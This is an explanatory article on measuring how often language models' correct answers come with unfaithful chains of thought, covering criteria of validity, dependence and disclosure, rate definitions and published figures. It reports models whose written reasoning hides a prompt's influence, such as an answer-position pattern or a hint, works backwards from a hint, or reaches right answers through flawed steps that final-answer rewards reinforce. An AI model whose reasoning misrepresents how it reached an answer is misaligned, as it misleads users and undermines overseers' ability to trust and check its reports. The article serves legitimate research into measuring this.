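# Measuring how often a language model's correct answers come with unfaithful reasoning

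## What does it mean for a model's written reasoning to be unfaithful?

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. If someone asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model will typically write that the hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, add 5, 12 and 13, and answer 30 cm. Models often answer hard questions more accurately when they write out their reasoning first. The text looks like a record of how the model got to its answer, and many people read it that way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and estimated that in 21.7% of them a central claim depends on the text reflecting the model's actual computation.

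That assumption can fail even when the answer is right. The text may contain mistakes that don't affect the answer, justify an answer the model already had, or leave out whatever determined it. An accuracy score doesn't measure any of this. Researchers can try to measure how often a model's correct answers come with such reasoning, and the resulting rate describes the trained model as a whole. But the rate depends heavily on what "unfaithful" means, and researchers use the word in more than one way.

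### Faithful, plausible and valid

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that the field conflated two properties of explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The distinction predates the habit of prompting models to reason aloud, and the paper dealt with earlier kinds of explanation, such as heat maps over the words of an input. In its example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real grounds. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge gives it legal weight even though it doesn't accurately reflect how the program made its prediction.

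They also concluded that people should not grade faithfulness by judging the quality of explanations. Anyone who could tell that way whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. By this argument, human graders measure plausibility.

Validity is different from faithfulness. A chain is valid if its steps are correct and lead to the answer, so one can check the mathematics or logic of the text without knowing anything about the model. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that the text can present a valid path to the solution that is not the computation the model performed.

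Turpin and colleagues extended this concern to chains of thought in 2023. Barez and colleagues report that Turpin's team reordered the options of multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, but their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern pointed to a wrong option, the models still produced detailed arguments for it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. This fall made the influence easy to see. If the pattern had pointed to the right option, accuracy would have risen or stayed the same, and the results would have looked normal.

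### Four outputs for one triangle

The triangle problem is enough to show how these properties come apart. Suppose a model answers 30 cm on four occasions, as follows.

| Output | Text of the chain | How the model got 30 | Valid? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out | √(25 + 144) = 13; 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 | It computed 13, wrote it down and added from there | Yes | Yes |
| Recalled | Same text | It had 30 from memory before it wrote a word | Yes | No |
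| Miscalculated | Hypotenuse = 16; then "adding the hypotenuse of 13", 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 | It used a 13 that it never derived in the text | No | No |
| Copied | Same text as the worked-out chain | It took 30 from a note in the prompt, and would have answered 32 without the note | Yes | No |

The miscalculated chain adapts an illustration from Barez and colleagues, who call the pattern silent error correction. A careful reader can catch it because the 16 and the 13 contradict each other. The other three chains are identical word for word, so reading them can't tell them apart. To detect the recalled answer, one has to alter the chain, for instance by deleting it or corrupting a step, and see whether the model still answers 30. To detect the copied answer, one has to remove the note, confirm that the answer changes, and check whether the chain mentioned the note. These checks correspond to three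 faithfulness criteria, or rules for deciding whether a chain passes: a validity criterion (the steps are right), a dependence criterion (the answer would change if the chain did) and a disclosure criterion (the chain mentions a known influence).

The criteria can disagree about the same chain, and not only because some tests are cruder than others. Imagine a model that writes 14 for the hypotenuse and then adds 5, 12 and 14 to get 30, when the true sum is 31. If the model actually carried the 14 forward and slipped by one, the chain is invalid but faithful, because it accurately records two errors that cancel. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *FAITHCOT-BENCH* that a chain may contain wrong steps and still show the model's actual process.

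Some papers use the word differently. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) applies "unfaithful reasoning" to correct answers with mistakes in the steps, which is a criterion of validity. The earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper required a faithful chain to be procedurally correct as well as accurate about the model. The 2026 version says that soundness is not strictly required, because the model can itself reason incorrectly, but it also lists soundness among conditions it calls jointly necessary. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in work on hallucination, "faithfulness" often means that an output sticks to what the user supplied, which has little to do with how the model reached it. A reported rate of unfaithful reasoning is therefore hard to interpret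 without knowing which definition was used.

Even the dependence criterion, which seems closest to capturing faithfulness, misses some unfaithful reasoning, because an answer can depend on a chain that misleads the reader. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about a program that computes a sequence of numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), adds ten to each one when writing it down, and subtracts the ten when reading it back. Changing the written list changes the final answer, but a reader who takes the written numbers at face value gets every one wrong.

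Direct evidence about what happens inside a model exists for only a few cases. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two paths in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. When researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. This explanation came after the answer, so it wasn't strictly a chain of thought. On problems with written reasoning, the researchers found both faithful and unfaithful reasoning in the same model. It did compute an easy square root that its chain reported. When given a cosine it could not easily calculate and a hint about the final answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find intermediate steps that would fit.

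### One output and a whole policy

The same model can reason faithfully on one question and unfaithfully on the next. It can also do both on the same question, because its output for a given prompt can vary. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. A policy is the trained model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, under fixed sampling settings. The term comes from reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the state as the prompt plus the text so far and the action as the next token.

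The notation in *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, splits an output into its two halves:

c ~ p_θ(· | p), then a ~ p_θ(· | p, c)

A model with weights θ samples a chain of reasoning c given the prompt p, then an answer a given both p and c. Its reasoning can be unfaithful because the answer is conditioned on the prompt as well as the chain. A note in the prompt can influence the answer without passing through the chain, and the model can also produce the answer from the prompt alone, without using the chain.

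Suppose a developer samples the triangle prompt 100 times and gets the correct answer, 30 cm, 90 times. The model worked the answer out in 70 of those outputs and recalled it in the other 20. Each output is either faithful or unfaithful, so the policy's rate of unfaithful reasoning among correct answers to this prompt is 20 out of 90, or about 22%. The developer can calculate a rate over a set of prompts in the same way.

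Someone who has just read a chain about their own medical question wants to know whether that chain is faithful, and the 22% is of little use for that. Shen and colleagues make this case, and criticise earlier studies for offering only population-level evidence. They had two experts label more than 1,000 chains from four models in four domains. Among the correct answers, the experts judged 605 chains faithful and 185 unfaithful, or 23%. That percentage pools the four models, so it is not the rate for any one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection also applies to the labels. Because nobody can observe the model's internal path, the experts looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, such as skipped steps. Their agreement was high after they had discussed their differences, which shows that they recognised the same signs. It does not show whether the signs track what went on inside the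 model, and a chain like the recalled answer above has no signs to find.

A developer can't tell from a single unfaithful chain of reasoning whether a round of training made the model's reasoning less trustworthy, since the old version could surely have produced one too. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They thought showing that a method is "not faithful" had therefore become too easy to be informative, and asked for graded measures of how faithful an explanation is and how likely it is to be faithful. One way to turn yes-or-no verdicts into a graded measure is to report the rate of unfaithful reasoning.

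We can't infer how often a model's reasoning is unfaithful from its accuracy. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, Shen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B answered 88.6% correctly against 75.3% for LLaMA3.1-8B, but had a higher share of unfaithful chains, 26.0% against 22.0% (counting right and wrong answers together). I would not rely on that four-point gap, however, because some 1,180 labelled chains over 16 pairings of model and dataset average about 74 per pairing, which makes the gap about three chains. We also can't measure the rate by tracing computations inside the model, at least with 2025 methods. Anthropic reported that understanding the result took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the computation.

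### What training does and does not reward

The developer's question arises because each of a model's several training stages yields a new policy. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of these stages for one openly released model family.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. The Olmo team then trained it on a smaller set of selected material that included some reasoning texts, so even the "base" model had been trained on examples of chains of thought.

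Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token objective on pairs of prompts and example responses. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before answering, the examples include long synthetic reasoning texts. The model learns to write similar text, whether or not that text affects its answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, so that it learns to favour the preferred kind. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that DPO does not need the separate reward model that conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback requires. The Olmo team used Qwen models to generate both responses in each pair, so that the two would differ in the quality of their reasoning.

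In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own responses, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For mathematics, the Olmo 3 checker returns 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the chain of thought.

Olmo 3 samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each response an "advantage", its reward minus the group's average. For example, six responses to the triangle problem might include the worked-out, recalled and miscalculated chains, which all end in 30, and three chains with wrong answers. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the average is 0.5. All three correct responses get an advantage of +0.5, and so does every token in them, including the mistaken 16. If all six had ended in 30, the advantages would all be zero, and the Olmo team discards such groups because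 they provide no training signal. In either case, training doesn't favor the worked-out chain over the recalled and miscalculated ones.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a reward for correct final answers is an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning, since a model can reach the right answer "through flawed logic or fortunate errors". They report that models trained on this reward still often write invalid proofs. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that such a reward allows a model to retrieve or guess the answer and then compose a justification.

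The obvious remedy is to reward the steps too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that step-by-step rewards give denser feedback but are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to exploit. They may also fail to measure whether the steps are valid. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) compared rewards with independent annotations of the steps and found that the rewards followed the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the process. Lucky guesses scored about as well as good solutions. This is true by construction for a final-answer reward, but the comparison also included two reward models built to grade steps. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to score whole proofs for rigour, which does address validity. But even a perfect grader of proofs would give the recalled and the copied chains full marks, because their mathematics is sound.

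RLVR does not necessarily make reasoning less faithful. On a hard problem a guess is rarely right, so a model that works the problem out is rewarded more often, and training favours working it out even though the reward doesn't depend on the steps. This advantage disappears on problems where memory or a hint in the prompt gives the right answer just as reliably. Finding out which effect is stronger requires measuring models before and after the training stage in question, as *RFEval* (2026) does for two model families.

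## How is the unfaithfulness rate defined, and out of which answers?

The 22% in the triangle example is a share of the correct answers only. In general, the unfaithfulness rate is a conditional probability:

U = P(chain fails the criterion | answer is correct)

Suppose we draw a question at random from a fixed set, put it into a fixed prompt template and sample one output from the policy. If the answer is wrong, we discard it and start again with a new question. U is the chance that the first correct answer we get has a chain that fails the criterion.

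Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) already used this definition for Google's mathematical model Minerva in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They read a sample of its answers and calculated what share of the correct ones had incorrect or incomplete reasoning. They called the result a "false positive rate", and later papers kept the name. The name is slightly unfortunate, because a statistician would call this figure a false discovery rate. In statistics, a false positive rate is a share of the actual negatives, which here would be all the flawed reasoning chains, whether or not their answers are correct.

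### The conditions are part of the definition

A model doesn't have one unfaithfulness rate that holds for all questions. For Minerva 62B, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated a rate below 5% on the easiest of five levels of competition problems and 30% on the hardest. (They used 20 questions per level, so the 30% is at most six answers.)

An extreme case is *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), which reports flawed reasoning in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5-thinking and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The researchers picked the 32 test questions because a baseline model sometimes answered them correctly, but always with flawed reasoning, so the baseline's rate on this set is 100% by construction. The results show that stronger models also make such errors, but 12 of 25 does not estimate how often o4-mini makes them on ordinary mathematics questions.

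The rate also depends on the answer format, even if the model reasons equally well in each format. Suppose half of a model's chains are valid and always give the right answer, while the other half end in a blind guess. On multiple-choice questions with five options, one guess in five is correct. Out of 100 outputs, 60 are then correct and 10 of those are guesses, so the rate is 17%. If the answer is an integer from 0 to 999, guesses are almost never correct and the rate is about 0.1%.

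Changing the prompt template can also change the reasoning. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) told three small models to verify each step before proceeding, and the average quality of their steps fell slightly in most tests. Giving the models relevant reference text raised step quality on questions that depended on facts. Advani measured these effects on step quality rather than on the unfaithfulness rate, but a rate calculated from the same scores would presumably change too.

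Temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, may affect the unfaithfulness rate less than one would expect. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, measured a related rate for GPT-4o-mini at three temperatures and found 13.1%, 13.7% and 12.7%. The limit on output length can matter a great deal, because a model that runs out of tokens never states an answer. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, raised the limit to 64,000 tokens for two Qwen3.5 models on a set of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 10.5% to 75.4% for one model and from 16.2% to 84.5% for the other. An unfaithfulness rate measured under the lower limit would cover only the answers that the models could reach in few tokens.

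### The joint rate

Multiplying the unfaithfulness rate by accuracy gives the joint rate, which is the share of all answers that are both correct and unfaithful. The rest of the correct answers are faithful:

P(correct and unfaithful) = accuracy × U

P(correct and faithful) = accuracy × (1 − U)

In the triangle example, 90% × 22% gives a joint rate of 20%, and the other 70% of outputs are correct and faithful.

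The joint rate and the unfaithfulness rate can rank models quite differently. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 solutions per problem from several models and had a trained evaluator score the steps. They report accuracy and the share of correct answers with wrong steps, which is an unfaithfulness rate under the validity criterion. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures by multiplication.

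| Model | Accuracy | Unfaithfulness rate | Joint rate | Correct with a valid chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B-PRM800K | 7.4% | 40.6% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| WizardMath-70B | 18.7% | 16.5% | 3.1% | 15.6% |
| WizardMath-7B-V1.1 | 31.0% | 16.7% | 5.2% | 25.8% |

LLaMA2-13B-PRM800K and WizardMath-70B have almost the same joint rate, although a correct answer from the LLaMA model is about two and a half times as likely to contain wrong steps. The LLaMA model's joint rate is low because it rarely answers correctly. The two WizardMath models have almost the same unfaithfulness rate, but the more accurate one has the higher joint rate because it produces more correct answers.

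### Counting correct chains

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give an estimator based on counts. Sample G outputs for a question. Let C be the number with a correct answer, and D the number with both a correct answer and a correct chain. Then, for that question:

P(CA) = C/G

P(CC|CA) = D/C

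CA stands for "correct answer" and CC for "correct chain". Wen and colleagues count a chain as correct if it is logically accurate and complete. That is a validity criterion, under which the question's unfaithfulness rate is 1 − D/C.

They wanted these counts for a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. Much of the evidence came from Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. With G samples, the standard estimate is:

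Pass@K = 1 − (G−C choose K) / (G choose K)

The fraction is the chance that K outputs drawn from the G are all wrong. As *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) notes, lucky guesses can inflate this metric when K is large, since a single correct answer earns the full score and nobody usually checks the reasoning. Wen and colleagues' alternative, CoT-Pass@K, has the same formula with D in place of C:

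CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G−D choose K) / (G choose K)

The gap between Pass@K and CoT-Pass@K depends on K, so it doesn't measure the unfaithfulness rate. For example, if a question has 10 samples, of which two are correct and one of those two has a valid chain, its unfaithfulness rate is 50%. At K = 1, Pass@K is 20% and CoT-Pass@K is 10%. At K = 5 they are 78% and 50%, and at K = 10 both are 100%. The gap goes from 10 points to 28 and then to zero, while the unfaithfulness rate stays the same. At K = 1 the gap equals the joint rate, (C − D)/G. At larger K it mostly depends on whether a question has at least a few correct answers with approved chains.

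Taşaltı and colleagues' results show how misleading the gap can be. They compared four older models (from the Qwen2.5 family) with six newer ones (Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4) on competition mathematics. At K = 1 the average gap was 2.7 points for the older models and 2.0 for the newer ones, which looks like hardly any difference. But their main judge, a language model, approved only 61.6% of the older models' correct answers, against 94.8% for the newer ones. The unfaithfulness rates are therefore 38.4% and 5.2%. The joint rates came out close together because the older models answered only about 7% of the time correctly and the newer ones about 38%. At K = 64 the gaps were 19.7 and 4.1 points. (The judge also approved nearly all the chains into which the researchers had planted a wrong number, so the true rates of invalid chains are probably higher.)

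If a model gets a question wrong in all G samples, C and D are both zero and D/C is undefined. Wen and colleagues' overall P(CC|CA) averages D/C over all M questions, and the formula has no rule for this case. Leaving the question out seems most natural, as it has no correct answers whose reasoning could be unfaithful, but then the average covers different questions for different models. Setting D/C to 0 would count every unsolved question as 100% unfaithful, so the rate would depend partly on accuracy, while setting it to 1 would raise a model's average for questions it never solved.

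This case is common on hard questions. Wen and colleagues label a training question "hard" if the base model got it wrong in all 64 samples, so the base model's D/C over those samples is undefined for every hard question. Very small values of C are also a problem, because with C = 1 the question's rate can only be 0% or 100%. Taşaltı and colleagues required at least 30 judged correct answers from each model on each benchmark in each mode. This avoids rates based on only a few answers, but it also removed the weakest models from the comparison.

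### Pooling and averaging

The unfaithfulness rate for a set of questions can be computed by pooling all the correct answers or by averaging the rates for each question, and the two methods can give very different results. Suppose a model answers question 1 correctly in 10 of 10 samples and question 2 correctly in 2 of 10, and one correct answer to each question has an unfaithful chain. Pooling gives 2 unfaithful out of 12, or 17%. Averaging the two questions' rates, 10% and 50%, gives 30%.

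The pooled figure is the chance that a correct answer picked at random from the whole collection has unfaithful reasoning. It is the relevant figure for someone collecting a model's correct outputs, for instance to train another model on them. The averaged figure is the chance of getting unfaithful reasoning when picking a question at random and then picking one of its correct answers at random. It better measures how the model does across the range of questions it can solve, but it is noisier, because the two correct answers to question 2 together count as much as the ten to question 1.

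The definition at the start of this section, which discards wrong answers and draws a new question, gives the pooled rate. Only the pooled rate can be multiplied by accuracy to get the joint rate. In the example, accuracy is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and 60% × 17% gives 10%, which matches the 2 unfaithful correct answers out of 20. Multiplying by the averaged rate would incorrectly give 18%. For the same reason, multiplying Wen and colleagues' averaged P(CA) and P(CC|CA) doesn't in general give CoT-Pass@1.

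Lewkowycz and colleagues averaged the unfaithfulness rates from their five difficulty levels, weighting each rate by how often the model answered correctly at that level, and got 8%. An unweighted average would be between 11% and 13%, because the hardest level, where the rate was 30%, would count as much as levels where the model was right far more often.

### Other denominators

Many published rates of unfaithful reasoning are not shares of correct answers at all. The expert labels that Shen and colleagues collected cover both right and wrong answers, so one can calculate several rates from the same chains:

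| Denominator | Unfaithful chains | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 185 | 790 | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 204 | 393 | 52% |
| All answers | 389 | 1,183 | 33% |

The joint rate, 185 out of 1,183, is 16%. The same labels can give an unfaithfulness rate of 16%, 23% or 33%, depending on how the rate is defined. *RFEval* scores faithfulness whether or not the answer is correct, so its figures are comparable to the 33% rate rather than the 23% rate.

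Experiments with hints often use a narrower denominator. The experimenter asks the model each question with and without a hint, keeps the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and counts how many of the chains of thought in those cases don't mention the hint. The hint usually points to a wrong answer, so most of the answers in the denominator are wrong, and this rate and U may be calculated from entirely different answers.

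Arcuschin and colleagues calculate the unfaithfulness rate as a share of question pairs. They asked 15 production models and one pretrained model questions such as whether a river lies south of another place, then the same question with the two places swapped. A model that reasons consistently should answer Yes to one and No to the other. The researchers sampled 10 responses per question and called a pair unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the pair met some further conditions, which checked that the model leaned towards Yes or No on that type of question. By this measure, 13.49% of the 4,834 pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, compared with two pairs (0.04%) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget.

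One can't convert these figures into a share of correct answers. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered No to one version 198 times out of 200, and wrongly answered No to the swapped version 126 times out of 200. The pair counts as unfaithful, but it contains 272 correct answers, and the test doesn't identify which of them, if any, had unfaithful chains. The threshold also hides smaller inconsistencies, so a model whose accuracy differed by 40 points on every pair would score 0%. Arcuschin and colleagues varied the thresholds and found that the ranking of models held up, so the measure is reasonable for comparing models. It is much less useful for estimating how much of a model's reasoning is unfaithful.

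Other papers count individual steps. *FaithRL* (2026), which presents a training method, tracks faithful and unfaithful steps separately for right and wrong answers. One bad step in a chain of twenty makes the whole chain invalid, even though it is only 5% of the steps.

Suppose one paper reports unfaithful reasoning in 13% of pairs for one model, and another reports it in 23% of correct answers for a second model. We can't conclude that the first model reasons more faithfully, even if both papers used the same questions and an equally good judge. To compare the models, someone would have to go back to the outputs and recount using the same denominator.

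### Should the rate cover only correct answers?

The main reason to look only at correct answers is that accuracy already counts the wrong ones, but it doesn't reveal unfaithful reasoning behind a correct answer. RLVR also reinforces correct answers regardless of the reasoning behind them, so these are the cases where training could make unfaithful reasoning more common.

A rate over all answers also tends to change with accuracy. In Shen and colleagues' data, 52% of the wrong answers had unfaithful chains, compared with 23% of the correct ones. If a model kept those two rates while its accuracy rose from 67% to 90%, its rate over all answers would fall from 33% to 26%, even though its reasoning had become no more faithful on either kind of answer. The problem is worse under the validity criterion, because valid steps can't lead to a wrong answer and so every wrong answer counts as unfaithful.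 By that measure, 96% of LLaMA2-13B-PRM800K's outputs in the earlier table are unfaithful, almost entirely because its accuracy is low.

Counting only correct answers leaves out many unfaithful chains. Of the 389 unfaithful chains that Shen and colleagues found, 204 came with wrong answers, and 123 of those 204 came from two of the four datasets, one on common misconceptions and one on biology. Someone who reads a chain to find out why a model made a mistake needs it to be faithful, and U doesn't cover those cases. Users also often ask a model because they don't know which answer is correct, so they can't limit their attention to correct answers. For the dependence and disclosure criteria, where a wrong answer can have a faithful chain, I think it makes sense to report the rate for wrong answers next to U.

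The other drawback is that the denominator depends on the model's skill. Two models that take the same test get different questions right, so their rates are computed over different sets of answers. If a model learns to solve harder questions, and its reasoning on those is less often faithful, U can rise even though nothing got worse on the questions it could already solve. This composition effect makes U awkward for comparing training stages. U can also fall without any improvement in reasoning, if a model stops guessing correctly on questions it never knew how to solve. It then has fewer unfaithful correct answers, so both its accuracy and U go down.

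## How often do correct answers rest on wrong steps?

Validity, meaning whether the steps are right, is the easiest of the three criteria to apply because a judge needs only the question and the text. Researchers still have to decide which mistakes count and who should look for them, and both choices can change the rate a lot.

### Marking the steps

The earliest studies relied on human annotators. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had annotators check model solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each annotator saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. In one problem, Tyrion changes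 his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every 2 days. The model correctly calculated 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get 12, the right answer.

Annotators checked 200 correct answers per model. After reinforcement learning on final answers, 19.8% of a 70-billion-parameter model's correct answers contained a major mistake, compared with 11.4% after supervised fine-tuning on human-written solutions. But the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% is an average across annotators, and would be 7.9% if both had to find a major mistake in an answer for it to count, or 31.7% if only one had to.

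Both figures also depend partly on how the researchers selected solutions, not just on the policy that generated them. For each problem, they sampled 96 solutions, found the most common answer and picked a random solution that reached it. When they used a reward model to help choose the solution, the share of the SFT model's correct answers that rested on wrong steps fell from 11.4% to 4.4%, although the policy was the same.

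A language model can mark far more chains than people can, but it may mark them differently. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and gave it the problem, the correct answer and the solution. Human annotators marked 859 of the same correct answers and found flaws in 304 (35%), while Gemini found flaws in 388 (45%). The annotators considered 93 of those 388 sound. The paper concludes that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations and reports a precision of 98.1%, but that figure is the share of solutions approved by Gemini that the annotators also considered sound.

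Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o and two open models were poor at detecting flawed chains of reasoning, so they used human marking for the main results in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*.

The third method uses a process reward model, a model trained to score individual steps. Xia and colleagues trained theirs on about 800,000 human labels of steps. It estimates the probability that each step is correct, whether or not the step is useful, and a chain fails if any step's probability is below 0.25. The researchers chose this threshold partly by checking two models' solutions by hand. For those two models, the method gives rates of 29.8% and 31.3%, close to the human figures of 29.2% and 28.3%. This is weak evidence that the method is accurate, because the same human checks helped set the threshold.

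A stricter cut-off can give a much higher rate. Advani counted reasoning as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on a scale of reasoning quality, and reported flawed reasoning behind 44% to 63% of three small models' correct answers on GSM8K. Uesato's annotators found rates of 11.4% and 19.8% on the same benchmark with an older model. The newer models probably didn't reason that much worse, so the scoring likely explains most of the difference.

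### What the studies found

All the rates below are shares of correct answers.

| Study | Model | Questions | Sample | Judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | Minerva 62B | MATH (school competition problems) | 20 questions at each of 5 levels | People | 8% |
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B model after SFT | GSM8K | 200 correct answers | People | 11.4% |
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B model after reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 200 correct answers | People | 19.8% |
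| Xia and colleagues | Ten models, 7B to 70B | MATH | 100 solutions per problem | Process reward model | 16.5% to 40.6% |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 2,000 solutions, right and wrong | Claude | 26.3% |
| *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Six multiple-choice benchmarks with images | 600 correct answers | People | 25% |
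| *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* | Two versions of Qwen3-4B | Four sets of competition problems | 859 correct answers | People | 35% |
| Advani | Three models, 7B to 8B | Science, mathematics and general knowledge | 10,734 chains, right and wrong | Score below 0.8 | 50% to 69% |

The table can't show whether models are improving, because the questions and judges change from row to row. Within a study, the rate usually rises as questions get harder, as it did for Minerva. Across the two Qwen3-4B models, annotators found flaws in the reasoning behind 44 of 316 correct answers on MATH (14%) and 124 of 236 on the much harder OlympiadBench (53%). For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images as well as text, the rate was 11% on ScienceQA and 64% on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems.

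A simple model from Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, helps to explain this. Let α be the chance that the policy reasons validly, and ε the chance that a flawed chain still ends in the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, accuracy is α + ε(1 − α). The unfaithfulness rate under the validity criterion is then:

U = ε(1 − α) / (α + ε(1 − α))

Suppose that 5% of flawed chains reach the right answer, on easy and hard questions alike. On easy questions, where 80% of chains are valid, U (the share of correct answers that come from flawed chains) is about 1%. On hard questions, where 10% are valid, U is 31%, because many more of the chains are flawed.

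Qwen2.5-VL-7B's result on MathVision fits this pattern. The model answered only 24.1% of the questions correctly. If 64% of those correct answers had flawed chains, then about 9% of all its chains were valid, and about 17% of the rest still led to correct answers. Guessing among five or six options would have roughly the same success rate.

ε can also be much larger. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about supplied material, reports that 49.5% of chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. (This is a share of flawed chains, so it corresponds to ε, not U.) In one pattern, the model ignored the supplied text and used a memorised fact that happened to agree with the expected answer. In another, it made a mistake and then corrected it.

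Xia and colleagues found that U levelled off at around 20% as models improved, whereas it would have kept falling if ε had stayed the same. Their figures imply that flawed chains reached the right answer about 4% of the time for WizardMath-70B and about 7% for the more accurate WizardMath-7B-V1.1. This may be because a better model's flawed chains are closer to being correct.

Sampling more solutions doesn't eliminate correct answers that rest on wrong steps. Wang and colleagues drew up to 256 solutions per problem and used a reward model to choose one. Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, but accuracy on final answers stayed higher than accuracy after people checked the steps. The gap was larger for Pass@N, another name for Pass@K.

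The style of the solutions also affects the rate. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, Wang's team found that correct answers rested on wrong steps more often for Llama-3.1-70B than for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a far smaller model specialised in mathematics. The Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors. In one solution it listed seven steps, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, without doing any of them, and then gave the correct answer, 245.

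Some newer results are much lower, such as Taşaltı and colleagues' 5.2% for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. After RLVR on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Ye's team found flaws in 8% of correct answers to test questions, or 6% when they filtered the training samples with a process reward model. The judge was again a version of Claude. The 26.3% before training came from a separate sample, so different questions may explain part of the drop.

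Other reported rates of flawed reasoning behind correct answers remain very high. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Among solutions with the right final answer, only 12.5% of those from OpenAI's o1 and 14.3% of those from o3-mini were fully correct, and none from o1-mini, DeepSeek R1 or Gemini 2.0 were. These are older models, and 12.5% and 14.3% equal one solution in eight and one in seven, so the samples may have been tiny. Olympiad problems also call for a proof, and a model can find the right number without one.

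Annotators can't check the full reasoning of some commercial models. OpenAI doesn't show users the raw reasoning of models such as o4-mini, so annotators have to judge the solution written afterwards. In *Curing Miracle Steps*, annotators noted that o4-mini's solutions were often too brief to assess properly, which may have raised its measured rate of correct answers that rest on wrong steps.

### Which mistakes count

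*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* sorts the flaws into six types. Four annotators reviewed solutions by Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning on final answers, and the paper counts 131 flaws:

| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | The model divides by x without checking that x isn't zero |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | It finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way |
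| Overgeneralisation | 21 | It tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares a rule true for all n |
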